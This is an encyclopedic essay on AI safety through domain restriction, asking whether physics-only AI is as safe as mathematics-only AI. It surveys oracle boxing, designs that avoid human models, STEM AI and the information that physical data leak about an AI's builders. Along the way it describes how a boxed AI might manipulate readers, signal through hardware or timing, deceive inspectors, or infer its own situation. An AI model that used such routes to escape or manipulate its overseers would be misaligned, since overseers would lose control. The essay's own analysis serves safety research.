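# Whether physics is as safe a subject for AI as mathematics

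## Why mathematics is called safe, and how physics came to be listed with it

Domain restriction is a strategy in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Developers who follow it limit a system's training data and tasks to one subject, hoping the system stays ignorant of everything else. The strategy is a response to the worry that a system far more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they never intended, and use whatever it knew about them and their surroundings to reach it. A domain-restricted system that knew only number theory would have little such knowledge to use.

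Mathematics is the usual choice for an AI limited to one subject. A mathematics-only system is given only formal statements and proofs, and many writers treat it as the clearest case of a powerful AI that could do little damage. Several proposals also include physics. A physics-only system would be given physical theory, measurements or simulations, and nothing about people or society. But physics describes the world, including the chips that AI systems run on, and engineers use it to build power stations and bombs. Whether a physics-only system would be as safe as a mathematics-only one depends on what "safe" means, and the proposals differ on that more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

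They draw on the older idea of an oracle, which in this literature is an AI that only answers questions and so affects the world only through the person who reads the answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes a more modest version, the domain-specific oracle, which a larger AI system consults about one subject. Its example is the computer algebra system, a program that solves equations and works out integrals. One of the first, Schoonschip, came out of quantum field theory, so computer algebra was linked to physics from the start. The paper mentions in passing that one could also speak of physics, cell biology or ethics oracles, but it analyses only mathematics. The definition applies equally to any subject, although an ethics oracle would plainly need to know a good deal about people.

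### Four properties under one word

People who call a subject safe for AI may have any of four properties in mind. One is ignorance of people. A system has this property if it contains no human model, meaning no part that represents how people think, choose or react. The property matters because a system that understands people could manipulate them. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier warning by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that an advanced oracle could guess each user's weaknesses and find the argument that would persuade that user to grant it power or liberty. Without a human model, it would have to argue without knowing those weaknesses.

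Ignorance of the actual world is a stronger condition. It requires that the system know no contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. The mass of the electron and the design of a computer chip are contingent, but the fact that there are infinitely many primes is not. Any specific plan with effects outside the computer has to draw on contingent facts. Since people are part of the world, a system that is ignorant of the world is also ignorant of people. But a system can be ignorant of people and still know other facts about the world, and most of the trouble with physics comes from this.

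If a user can verify an answer without relying on the system that produced it, the system's motives matter much less. Finally, a system may have no means of acting, with no robot arms, no network connection, and an output too narrow to carry anything except the answer. Operators decide this when they install the system, and their decision has little to do with the subject it studies.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published no conventional paper and released the proof only as source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The Lean community then announced its full confidence in the result,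 according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The proof is about as checkable as an answer can be, yet Claude is a general-purpose model with broad knowledge of people and the world. Lean confirms that each step follows from the last, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the right one (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

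### The case for mathematics, and its price

A mathematics-only system seems to have all four properties. Formal statements mention no people. Theorems would also hold in a universe with other physical laws, so the system can't learn which universe it is in from any number of them. The checker can be very small. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) puts the verification program at 300 lines of Python, however complex the proofs. Finally, a proof has no effect until someone reads it.

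The most determined attempt to secure all four at once is a thought experiment, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a half-finished dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, Bob finds a way for it to do harm, and Alice restricts it further after each objection. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves, so she runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the person who reads the answers, so she tells it nothing about humans. It might still deduce a lot from its own code, so she limits its answers to a few bits, and then controls their timing as well, since a delay can carry a message. She ends with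 a system that proves theorems from the standard axioms of set theory, and people choose the theorems in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs a 1 or a 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

Bob concedes that this might work but says the box is now useless. Alice answers that it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob replies that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and his colleagues study the theory of AI alignment, most of the work is thinking up the theorems, so the box would have advanced their field by perhaps a month. If the box may also suggest theorems, it again has ample opportunity to influence the people who design AI.

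"Useless" here means unable to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI, which is what the speakers want a system to do. The companion entry *relevant limited AI* states that nobody has a plan for doing this with only the ability to tell which theorems are provable. Alice's example of a question for the box was the Riemann hypothesis. A general-purpose model has since helped to answer it, but the answer does not seem to have brought Bob's aim any closer.

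People turn from mathematics to physics because they want an AI to change material circumstances, whether by curing diseases or by building new machines, and for that it needs to know how matter behaves. Giving it this knowledge means giving up some of the safety of the sealed box, and the proposals differ over which part to give up.

### What the proposals let in and keep out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, would let an AI learn about the world but keep it ignorant of people. They urge safety researchers to work on designs without human models, and their main argument is about auditing. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the AI knows only about transit, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it also has a model of what inspectors approve of, it may have put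 some of its effort into making the design look good, which makes the inspection less reliable. They compare this to a student who studies past test papers instead of the material. The argument matters most in subjects where no short program can check the work, so people have to judge it.

Their other arguments concern accidents. If a programming error reverses the sign of a system's objective, a system meant to solve puzzles does something pointless, while one built around human preferences may pursue the opposite of what people want. OpenAI had a small case of this when it trained its early language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward while the staff were asleep, and by the end of training the model produced only the sexually explicit text that raters had marked lowest.

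Kumar and Garrabrant give "theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing" (building objects atom by atom) as examples of tasks that need no human model. Neither task requires knowledge of people, but they differ greatly in how much knowledge of the world they require. A theorem prover needs no contingent facts, while a manufacturing system needs a great many, from the charge of the electron to the behaviour of real surfaces at real temperatures.

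A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools to inspect its internal workings and make sure it was not modelling anything outside those subjects. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger expects that a model with no complex picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick anyone. His practical reason for going beyond mathematics is that AI for protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

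Protein folding is less abstract than a theorem, since a protein's shape depends on charges, water and temperature in the physical world. Hubinger does not limit how much of that world an "abstract" subject may include. He focuses on humans, and he acknowledges the plan's other weaknesses. He thinks the best STEM systems would, in the limit, probably have goals that set them against humans, so the plan works only if training never produces one. A model that considers only its sandbox could still create another that considers the world outside it. A STEM system also could not help align later AI systems, because that work requires thinking about humans, yet its technology might make those systems easier to build. As a partial remedy, he suggests using it for whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software, though he has doubts about how much this would help. It is also unclear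 how a system could study brains in such detail without learning about people.

The preference for AI that understands matter rather than minds is most explicit in Yudkowsky's version, the "behaviorist genie". A genie is an AI that carries out assigned tasks. According to its Arbital entry, this one could be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, but could model minds only through an approved class of simple models. The name refers to B. F. Skinner and the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided talk of inner mental life. The entry lists four dangers that the restriction might reduce: a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a sentient being, and the system might deceive or manipulate its programmers, redesign itself, or reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. The hope of discouraging self-redesign is in tension with the permission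 to understand technology, since computers are technology, and the entry claims only that the restriction would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible".

Enforcement would be hard because the designers would need to detect every attempt to model a human or anything humans had partly affected, which in a physics laboratory includes everything in the room. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the entry that the idea seemed too unlikely to become relevant to be worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained.

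Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) had started with a different aim, to separate the ability to learn from the knowledge that learning produces. In his scheme, an advanced AI first writes the most compact program that can still learn anything (MDL stands for minimum description length). Facts take up room, so the program leaves them out. It omits vocabulary, for example, because vocabulary is bulky and easy to teach again, and because the learner can't know in advance which language its teachers will use. The developers then control exactly which information they give the learner and train it into a narrow specialist, a step Drexler calls knowledge metering.

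Drexler presumes that the knowledge a compact learner has to keep lies within the formal sciences, which he lists as mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. His table puts physics among the natural sciences, with biology and chemistry. He took the table from Wikipedia, so the placement alone is weak evidence of his view of physics. The surrounding text is stronger evidence, because there he describes chemistry as contingent on physical parameters such as the mass of the electron, and groups it with the historical and biological knowledge that the learner can do without. On this account, any system that can learn already has some mathematics, but it has physics only if somebody decides to add it.

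Drexler allows developers to add physics. His examples of specialists include theorem provers and systems that solve the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft, and an appendix sketches an architecture for engineering. Developers would supply the physics that the task requires and leave out language, politics and geophysics. Drexler admits that in some domains it is very hard to judge how much a specialist might infer from what it is given. He also warns that developers could combine safe specialists into a risky system.

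| Proposal | Lets in | Keeps out | Place of physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability oracle (Arbital) | Formal statements and proofs | People, hardware, the outside world | Excluded |
| Knowledge metering (Drexler) | Formal sciences, plus the facts that a task needs | All other contingent facts | Apart from mathematics, admitted by the dose |
| Avoiding human models (Kumar and Garrabrant) | Tasks that people can specify without reference to people | Human models | Beside mathematics |
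| STEM AI (Hubinger) | Abstract science, engineering and mathematics | Humans, and anything else outside the sandbox | Beside mathematics |
| Behaviorist genie (Arbital) | Material objects and technology | Detailed models of minds | Part of the intended expertise |

Physics therefore belongs on the list if the test is whether the subject leaves an AI ignorant of people, since neither Maxwell's equations nor a table of particle masses contains a model of people. It doesn't belong if the test is whether the AI stays ignorant of the world, because even one measured constant is a contingent fact. Mathematics passes both tests, so a writer who uses it as the example doesn't have to say which test applies, and a reader can easily assume that physics passes the stricter one too. The remaining properties don't settle whether physics belongs on the list. A program can check a physicist's derivation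 but can't tell from it whether the theory is true of the world, and a sealed chamber works the same way for any subject.

Even keeping an AI ignorant of people is a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that tasks that look independent of people, including abstract puzzles, leak a little information about the people who set them. A collection of theorems reveals something about what mathematicians find interesting, and a collection of experiments would show which temperatures and energies its makers can reach and which materials they care about. This information falls far short of a model of people that an AI could use to manipulate anyone.

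### Shah's objection and Garrabrant's reply

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts that avoiding human models is a good use of effort, and he and Garrabrant argued the question in a public conversation in 2021. His central objection is that it limits oversight. The people who train an AI can score its results alone, or they can also judge the reasoning behind them. Scores for results can be fairly independent of humans, particularly when a simulation produces them. But there seems to be no neat standard of good reasoning that is independent of humans, so the judges apply their own, and the system picks up information about them. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, whereas in a system for sales or marketing it would add about one per cent. A developer who insists that the system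 stay ignorant of people therefore has to give up supervising how it thinks. The system would have to use something like an evolutionary search to discover how to reason, with nobody to correct the strange methods it might find.

Garrabrant accepts that cost. He had himself argued that oversight brings human information with it, a point Shah said he had not appreciated before. But he replies that allowing human models carries a different kind of risk. He suggests that, with perhaps twenty years of work, inspectors could learn to tell a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He sees no hope that they could tell a model that thinks about people for legitimate reasons from one that does so in order to manipulate them. Inspectors might therefore be able to check compliance with a complete ban on human models. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk was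 greater, only that far fewer researchers were working on the route without human models.

Shah was willing to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he expected systems without human models to be less useful than their rivals, and he rated the chances of the human-supervised route more than a hundred times higher. He also thought the protection would weaken as systems improved. He mostly accepted that ignorance of people would keep a system somewhat smarter than humans from betraying them successfully. A vastly smarter system, if it had goals of its own, would seek resources. That would give it a reason to study the outside world, where it would find people and could learn about them quickly. How soon it did so would depend partly on what it already knew about the world, and a physics-only system would already know something.

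## What physical knowledge contains that mathematical knowledge does not

How much a physics-only system would know about the outside world depends on what its developers train it on. "Physics" includes both proofs about wave equations and tables of measurements from a chip factory, which differ greatly in how much they reveal. One way to sort such material is a test from the alignment literature: whether the system's training inputs would have been just as likely in another universe, with different physics and different builders. In the example given with the test, atoms in the other universe obey the Bohr model (the 1913 theory in which electrons circle the nucleus on a few permitted orbits), and the AI developers are octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds. If the inputs are equally likely in both universes, the system can't use them to tell which one it is in.

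The reason is a basic rule of probability. Write "here" for our universe and "there" for the other. Once the system has seen some data, its odds should be

P(here | data) / P(there | data) = [P(data | here) / P(data | there)] × [P(here) / P(there)].

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits. If the ratio is 1, the data provide zero bits of evidence and training leaves the odds unchanged. This guarantee is unusually strong because it holds however capable the system is, while many safeguards weaken as systems improve. But it does not change the starting odds, so a system that favours simple theories might still guess that it lives in a universe like ours. It also assumes that no information about the hardware leaks into the computation, which is a separate problem.

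Text gathered from the web clearly fails the test. Formal proofs pass, because the octopuses would reach the same theorems from the same axioms. Self-play in Go also passes, because a program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with only the rules and learns from games against itself. The rules are a small piece of human culture, since nothing in logic requires a 19-by-19 board, but they fit on a page and reveal little about the people who play. This may be why many people feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero would be harmless.

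### A simulator as a compromise

An AI that only plays Go cannot help an engineer. One compromise is to train a system in a simulator of Newtonian mechanics containing fairly rigid objects of random shapes. Because the shapes are random, the system could learn how things collide, balance and fit together without learning what objects humans make.

The compromise is riskier than Go because Newton's laws are approximately true in our universe. They may be roughly true in the Bohr universe as well, since Bohr kept classical mechanics for the orbits, so comparing our universe with that one makes the simulator look safer than it is. The simulator would clearly be evidence for our universe over one with four dimensions of space. If the developers set gravity to 9.8 metres per second squared, the simulator also contains a fact about the surface of the Earth.

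Skills learned in such simulators carry over to real objects. *SimToolReal* (2026) describes a program that learned to control a robot hand entirely in simulation, by moving computer-generated, tool-like shapes into random positions. The robot then handled real tools it had not trained on, from thin markers to thick hammers, in 120 trials that covered 24 tasks. It did 37 per cent better than earlier methods that copied human motions or used a fixed grip. Its makers chose tool-like shapes because they wanted the robot to use tools, so this training set fails the test more plainly than random shapes would. But any simulator is useful to engineers only to the extent that what happens in it also happens in the real world, and a system trained in it learns about the world to the same extent.

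### How contingent chemistry is

Drexler was right to call chemistry contingent, since it could easily not have existed. *The Multiverse and Particle Physics* (2016) gives the electron's mass as 0.511 MeV. If it were above 1.29 MeV, about two and a half times the actual value, a hydrogen atom would decay into a neutron and a neutrino. If it were well above 10 MeV, all the protons in atoms would combine with electrons, and only neutral matter would remain. Other particles in the electron's family are up to 3,500 times as heavy, so a universe without atoms is easy to imagine.

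Within the range that permits atoms, the electron's exact mass matters much less. *QCD and Natural Philosophy* describes the usual approximation, which treats nuclei as infinitely heavy and light as infinitely fast. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, then gives the energy of the electrons for each arrangement of nuclei. Molecules are the arrangements where this energy reaches a local minimum. The only continuous quantities in the calculation are Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass. Planck's constant only converts units, and the three together fix the Bohr radius, which sets the overall scale of length. This leaves no adjustable number, and the paper calls the result a "zero-parameter theory". If electrons were somewhat heavier, molecules would keep their shapes and shrink in proportion.

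*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by choosing units in which all three quantities equal 1. It adds that the corrections depend on two small numbers. One is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and determines the size of relativistic effects. The other is the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, about 1/1,800, which determines the size of the effects of the nuclei's motion. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe -- and Others* (2019) also derives the basic properties of atoms and molecules from these two numbers.

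A capable system needs hardly any measured numbers to do a good deal of chemistry, which should worry a developer who hopes to keep chemistry out by withholding measurements. The system does need to know that matter consists of electrons and nuclei that obey this equation, which they do not obey in the Bohr universe. That fact about matter contains most of what is contingent in the theory of molecules. A system would have to learn separately which molecules are common on Earth, because that depends on history.

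### Six items, sorted

The test gives different verdicts on six pieces of knowledge that a physicist might use in a single week.

| Item | As likely in the other universe? | What a system could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem that a well-behaved differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point | Yes | Nothing about the world |
| Newton's laws as bare equations | Nearly | That somebody found these equations worth studying |
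| The measured fine-structure constant | No | Which physics holds, and how well the builders can measure |
| The band gap of silicon | No | How one solid behaves, and that the builders care about it |
| The mass of the Earth | No | A fact about one particular planet |
| The layout of a real chip | No | How the builders compute and manufacture |

Newton's laws are a borderline case because whether they count as mathematics or physics depends on what accompanies them. The rule that acceleration equals force divided by mass, for any choice of force, defines a family of differential equations that the octopuses might study for pleasure. It becomes a claim about the world only when somebody adds that real objects move this way. A physics-only system would hardly ever be trained on the equations alone, since its training data would also include measurements that fit them.

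The fine-structure constant contains information about the universe but very little about its inhabitants. Baez (2011), in *How Many Fundamental Constants Are There?*, explains that the numerical value of a constant with units, such as the speed of light in metres per second, is partly a human artifact because it changes with the units. The fine-structure constant has no units, so any physicists in our universe would find the same value. A developer who wanted to provide an AI with physics but not its builders' customs could therefore convert every quantity to a pure number, removing units such as the metre and the kilogram. The number of digits would still show how precise the builders' instruments were. Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2024), in the standard reference tables, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, give the constant to within 1.6 parts in ten billion.

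Silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through the crystal, is about 1.1 electronvolts, or 0.04 of the natural unit of energy for atoms. A strong enough system could calculate that number from the Schrödinger equation, the charge of the silicon nucleus and the arrangement of the atoms, so it would learn almost nothing from being given the value. It would learn more from the fact that the builders chose to measure silicon out of all possible solids. If it understood what a band gap does, it could guess that they make electronics from silicon. Even the tables of fundamental constants offer such hints, since Mohr and colleagues devote a chapter to the spacing of atoms in silicon crystals.

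The mass of the Earth is partly predictable. *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* (Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues, 2005) lists rough formulas that use only the constants of physics and give about 10^24 kilograms for a habitable planet and 100 kilograms for a person. The Earth's actual mass is 5.97 × 10^24 kilograms, and the difference comes from accidents in the formation of the solar system. Such facts belong to the initial conditions, the state of a physical system at some moment, without which the laws of physics can't predict anything. They also help an AI system with self-location, which means knowing where and when it is in the world it describes, and what machine it is running on. A chip layout helps most, because the system might be running on that design.

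### Counting bits

A measured constant carries about 3.3 bits of information for each decimal digit known, because each digit is one of ten possibilities and log₂ 10 is about 3.3. The fine-structure constant carries about 32 bits at its current precision.

Baez counts 26 constants without units from which, in principle, all the others follow. Twelve are particle masses, including those of the six quarks, and two are the strengths of the electromagnetic and strong forces. Four describe how quarks change into one another, seven describe neutrinos, and the last is the energy density of empty space. Tegmark and colleagues also count 26 for particle physics, but their list is slightly different. They include a number that experiments can't yet distinguish from zero, which Baez leaves out, and they group the energy density of empty space with the five further parameters that cosmology requires.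 The total depends on the theory, and Wilczek (2007), in *Fundamental Constants*, calls the notion of a fundamental constant "heavily theory-laden".

Writing 26 constants to ten digits each takes about 860 bits, or 108 bytes, which would fit in a single text message. The measured digits in the 2005 table by Tegmark and colleagues come to far less, very roughly a hundred bits. For example, the number that fixes the mass of the up quark is 0.000016, give or take 0.000007, which is barely one digit. Better experiments have since added to the total, but it remains tiny.

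Physics adds more risk to mathematics than a text message's worth of information would suggest. The Pioneer 10 spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1972, carries a plaque meant to show any aliens who find it where it came from. Fourteen lines run from the Sun towards pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses. Beside each line is the pulsar's period, written as a binary number in units based on the hydrogen atom. Exploring Binary's *Binary Code on the Pioneer 10 Spacecraft* transcribes the fourteen periods as 413 binary digits in total, less than half of 860. Wolfram Science notes that some of those digits are zeros added as padding, so the real content is smaller, although the lengths and angles of the lines add a little.

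According to Freitas's *Xenology*, a finder could use the map to locate the Sun to within 60 light-years, narrowing it to one of about a thousand stars. Because pulsars slow down at a known rate, the finder could also work out roughly when the spacecraft left. The constants of physics would reveal none of this, however precisely they were given, because as far as anyone knows they are the same in every galaxy.

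The mass of the Earth is a smaller example. Physicists know the strength of gravity only to about 2 parts in 100,000, which limits how precisely they can know the Earth's mass in kilograms. The known value therefore contains about 15 bits of information, roughly half as many as the fine-structure constant, but those bits describe the planet where the AI's builders live.

The plaque also shows that the value of a fact depends on what else its reader knows. The pulsar periods would help a finder who had surveyed the Galaxy, but they would be fourteen arbitrary numbers to a system that had never seen such a survey. This is partly why Drexler found inferred knowledge so hard to bound. A developer can count the bits in each file, but a system may infer a location by combining two files that are harmless on their own.

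### Whether mathematics leaks physics too

An obvious objection is that mathematics isn't as free of physics as the test assumes, because mathematicians have never chosen their subjects at random. Much of the theory of differential equations grew out of work on heat, sound, fluids and planets. Physicists devised the Yang–Mills equations to describe forces between particles, and geometers now study them for their own sake. Octopuses made of Bohr atoms would have had less reason to develop the theory of the Schrödinger equation. A large library of theorems will therefore contain many about equations that hold in our universe, so strictly speaking it fails the test.

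The leak is small, but the objection is more serious than the number of bits suggests. If a system could think of a thousand equally plausible equations for the behaviour of matter, and the library's emphasis singled out one of them, the system would gain log₂ 1,000 bits, or about ten. Those ten bits could let it correctly guess that the Schrödinger equation governs its builders' matter, with the usual electrical attraction between charges. It could then calculate the shapes of molecules without making any measurements.

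A system trained only on mathematics would be guessing which equations describe the real world. Mathematicians also study hundred-dimensional spaces and many equations that describe nothing real, and theorems about these look no different from theorems about equations that do. A measured spectrum of hydrogen would be strong evidence for the right equation, but a mathematics-only system never sees such measurements, which are ordinary training data for a physics-only system.

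Developers can also do more to reduce the leak in mathematics. They can strip out names and comments, which often mention physicists or applications, or have a program generate random problems from the axioms. These problems may be less interesting, but they are still mathematics. If developers removed the measurements from physics and chose the equations at random, they would be left with mathematics and lose the practical benefits that made them turn to physics.

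The border between physical and mathematical knowledge could move. Baez writes that most physicists would like a theory from which they could calculate all the constants, although for now this is a dream. *The Multiverse and Particle Physics* describes the fine-structure constant as the most likely of them to have such an explanation. If physicists found one, anyone could compute the constant, as they can pi. A mathematics-only system that came across the right theory could work out the constant's value, but it could not tell that the theory was true.

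### From pure theory to applied data

Physicists have redrawn the line between laws and mere facts several times. As Tegmark and colleagues recount, Ptolemy and others tried to explain round planets and circular orbits as laws of nature, and Kepler and Newton reclassified them as initial conditions. Some theories of the early universe would also reclassify parts of today's laws as initial conditions, which could differ from one vast region of space to another. A developer who decided to admit laws and exclude facts would be relying on a distinction that may change again.

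It is more useful to think of a scale that runs from theorems to equations people study because of physics, laws presented as true, measured constants, the properties of particular materials, records of particular places, and finally the designs of the builders' own machines. Items further along the scale generally fit fewer possible worlds and reveal more about where the system is and who made it. The order is approximate. For example, the band gap of silicon adds little information about the laws of nature but more about the builders.

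Real training data cover much of this range. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 15 terabytes of physical simulations, in 16 datasets, for training neural networks to predict how physical systems develop. A physics-only system might well learn from a collection like this. The documentation for *The Well* gives "No people" as the answer to a standard question about whether the data relate to people.

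Some of the datasets are near the theoretical end. In one, sound waves travel through randomly generated mazes whose walls and passages have arbitrary densities, so the octopuses could have made it. Others simulate supernovae and the debris of merging neutron stars. These depend on how real matter behaves under extreme conditions, but they would do little to help anyone find the Earth.

The planetswe dataset, by contrast, simulates a simplified atmosphere over the Earth's actual topography, with daily and yearly cycles, and starts each run from real weather records. Training on it would keep a system ignorant of people, but the system could still learn about the world, including the shape of the Earth's mountain ranges. A dataset's size does not indicate whether it contains this kind of information. The maze simulations take up 311 gigabytes and planetswe 186, but only planetswe contains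 a map of the Earth.

Developers who want the most capable model have a reason to use the whole range of physical data, because variety helps a model transfer to new problems. *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) presents a physics foundation model, a neural network that learns from many kinds of physical data and then adapts to new problems. Its training data covers nineteen scenarios from fields including astrophysics and geoscience, and *Physics Steering* (2025) identifies the Well as a source of that data. A developer who cared about the alternate-universe test would have to go through such a collection file by file and accept a narrower model.

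A system can also learn about the world from the requests users send after training. Drexler warns that in some fields a stream of tasks can carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He suggests restarting the system from a saved copy for each task, so that it can't accumulate what it learns. This would help with a long series of small hints, but less with a single request to improve the layout of a real chip, because the request itself contains a detailed description of the builders' technology.

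## Whether knowing the laws of physics amounts to knowing the world

Suppose a developer trains a system only on the laws of physics, withholding everything else, including maps, chip layouts and requests about real machines. Suppose the system also learns those laws perfectly, which real networks may not do. Physicists call a complete set of such laws a theory of everything. In *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, Hartle asks how much people would know about the world if they had such a theory, and answers "Not all that much," although the name suggests that a system with one would know the world, including its own operators.

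### Laws, initial conditions and self-location

A law of motion relates the state of a system at one moment to its state at the next. Newton's laws apply to every possible throw of a tennis ball, so they can't alone determine the path of a particular throw. Predicting where the ball will land also requires its initial conditions, which are the place, direction and speed of the throw.

In *Essay on probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature, knew the situation of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of this data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. People often remember him as saying that knowing the laws would be enough to predict everything. But without the data about objects, the intelligence could predict nothing, because it would have endless possible histories and no reason to prefer one.

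His own example, Halley's comet, shows why the data are needed. Edmond Halley recognised that the comet of 1682 was the one observers had recorded in 1531 and 1607, and he announced that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. Both men relied on Newton's laws, but nobody could have predicted the comet's return from those laws without records of where it had been.

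The facts that the laws of physics leave out would take up far more space than the laws themselves. Hartle estimates that 10 or 20 megabytes would hold the fundamental laws, even with the textbooks students need to understand them. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at one moment would fill about 10^81 compact discs, more than anyone could make from all the matter in its planets, stars and galaxies. The laws are short partly because physicists leave so much out of them. Wigner, in *Classic texts* (2009), says that people find laws by attributing the world's complications to something they call accidental, so that what remains is simple enough to have laws.

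Quantum mechanics limits prediction further, since even a complete description of the initial state gives only probabilities. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann used to ask Hartle why he wasn't rich if he knew the wave function of the universe, the quantum description of its whole state. Hartle replies that an immense calculation would probably give a 50 per cent chance of London share prices rising tomorrow. He attributes most of the regularities of biology, economics and human history to what Gell-Mann called "frozen accidents", chance events with lasting consequences. These regularities are consistent with the laws of physics but don't follow from them.

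Knowing the world also requires knowing one's location in it. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with the string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. Every finite pattern of binary digits occurs somewhere in this string, so if a finite string could encode the whole history of our universe, that history would occur there too. A very short program can print the string, so in a sense the program is a theory of everything, but it is useless to observers who don't know where in the string they are. Hutter therefore counts a theory as complete only if it includes the observer's location.

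In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) consider a universe so big that exact copies of everything we have recorded exist in many places. The laws and the initial state give probabilities for what such a universe contains, but not which copy is us. To predict their own next observation, physicists must add an assumption about how likely they are to be each copy. An AI system faces a more ordinary version of this problem, since it can't work out from the laws of physics which planet it is on, what the date is or which machine it is running on.

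### Anderson on rebuilding the world

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic argument that even a very good physicist could not reconstruct the universe from its fundamental laws. Philip Anderson, who worked on the physics of solids at Bell Laboratories, accepted that everything, including our minds and bodies, obeys those laws. But he argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. He ranked the sciences from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology and the social sciences, and insisted that none of them is just an application of the one before.

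Anderson started with ammonia, a molecule that chemists describe as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. The only states that stay the same over time are equal mixtures of the two orientations, so none of them is a pyramid. Anderson challenged readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from the fundamental laws without first thinking of the pyramid. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Although the laws treat left and right alike, each large molecule stays in the left- or right-handed form in which it was made.

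Anderson used superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, as an example of how hard it can be to work out the behavior of matter from known laws. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they knew every law they needed. Anderson suggested that an intelligent creature made of gas, living on Jupiter, might be just as baffled by an ordinary crystal.

These examples involve two different obstacles, and only one would reliably stop a very capable AI. The laws already contained the explanation of superconductivity, but physicists lacked the right idea. A better physicist might have found it in far less than 30 years, so it would be unwise to base a safety plan on this kind of difficulty. In the sugar example, all the sugar molecules that living things make twist in the same direction, whereas ordinary chemical synthesis produces equal numbers of both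 kinds. As far as anyone knows, life could have used the other kind. The choice is a single bit of information that no amount of skill could extract from the laws.

### From the laws to the operators

Still, a system could become dangerous just by working out enough about its own situation, without reconstructing the whole world. It could infer much of this by reasoning about what kinds of things exist. This is the strongest argument for the view that knowing physics amounts to knowing the world.

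A capable system could work out much of chemistry with hardly any measured numbers. To predict stars, it would also need gravity, nuclear physics and what seem to be only a few facts about how the universe began. Hartle notes that the universe is much the same in every direction on large scales, and that the earliest light we can see varies in temperature by only about 30 millionths of a degree. Gravity amplified the early universe's slight unevenness into galaxies. A system that knew this could expect enormous numbers of stars, many with planets, and could calculate roughly how heavy the stars are and how long they last.

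The system could then ask which kinds of chemistry might support life. Anderson thought life seems to require a structure regular enough to read but with parts that can vary, as in DNA. A good enough chemist might think of such molecules without having seen one. The system couldn't tell which kinds of life had arisen or how often, but with so many planets it might reasonably expect some. From physics and mathematics it could also work out that living things might build computers, and which materials would make good switches.

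An AI that knows the laws of physics can also use the fact that it is running, which isn't in any of those laws. A computer that receives well-posed physics problems probably didn't form by accident, so the system could infer that somebody built it and wants answers. It could also rule out most of the universe as its location, since no computer would survive inside a star. A mathematics-only system could also suspect that somebody had chosen its theorems, but it could infer much less about its makers or hardware because it wouldn't know what kinds of matter or machine are possible in its world.

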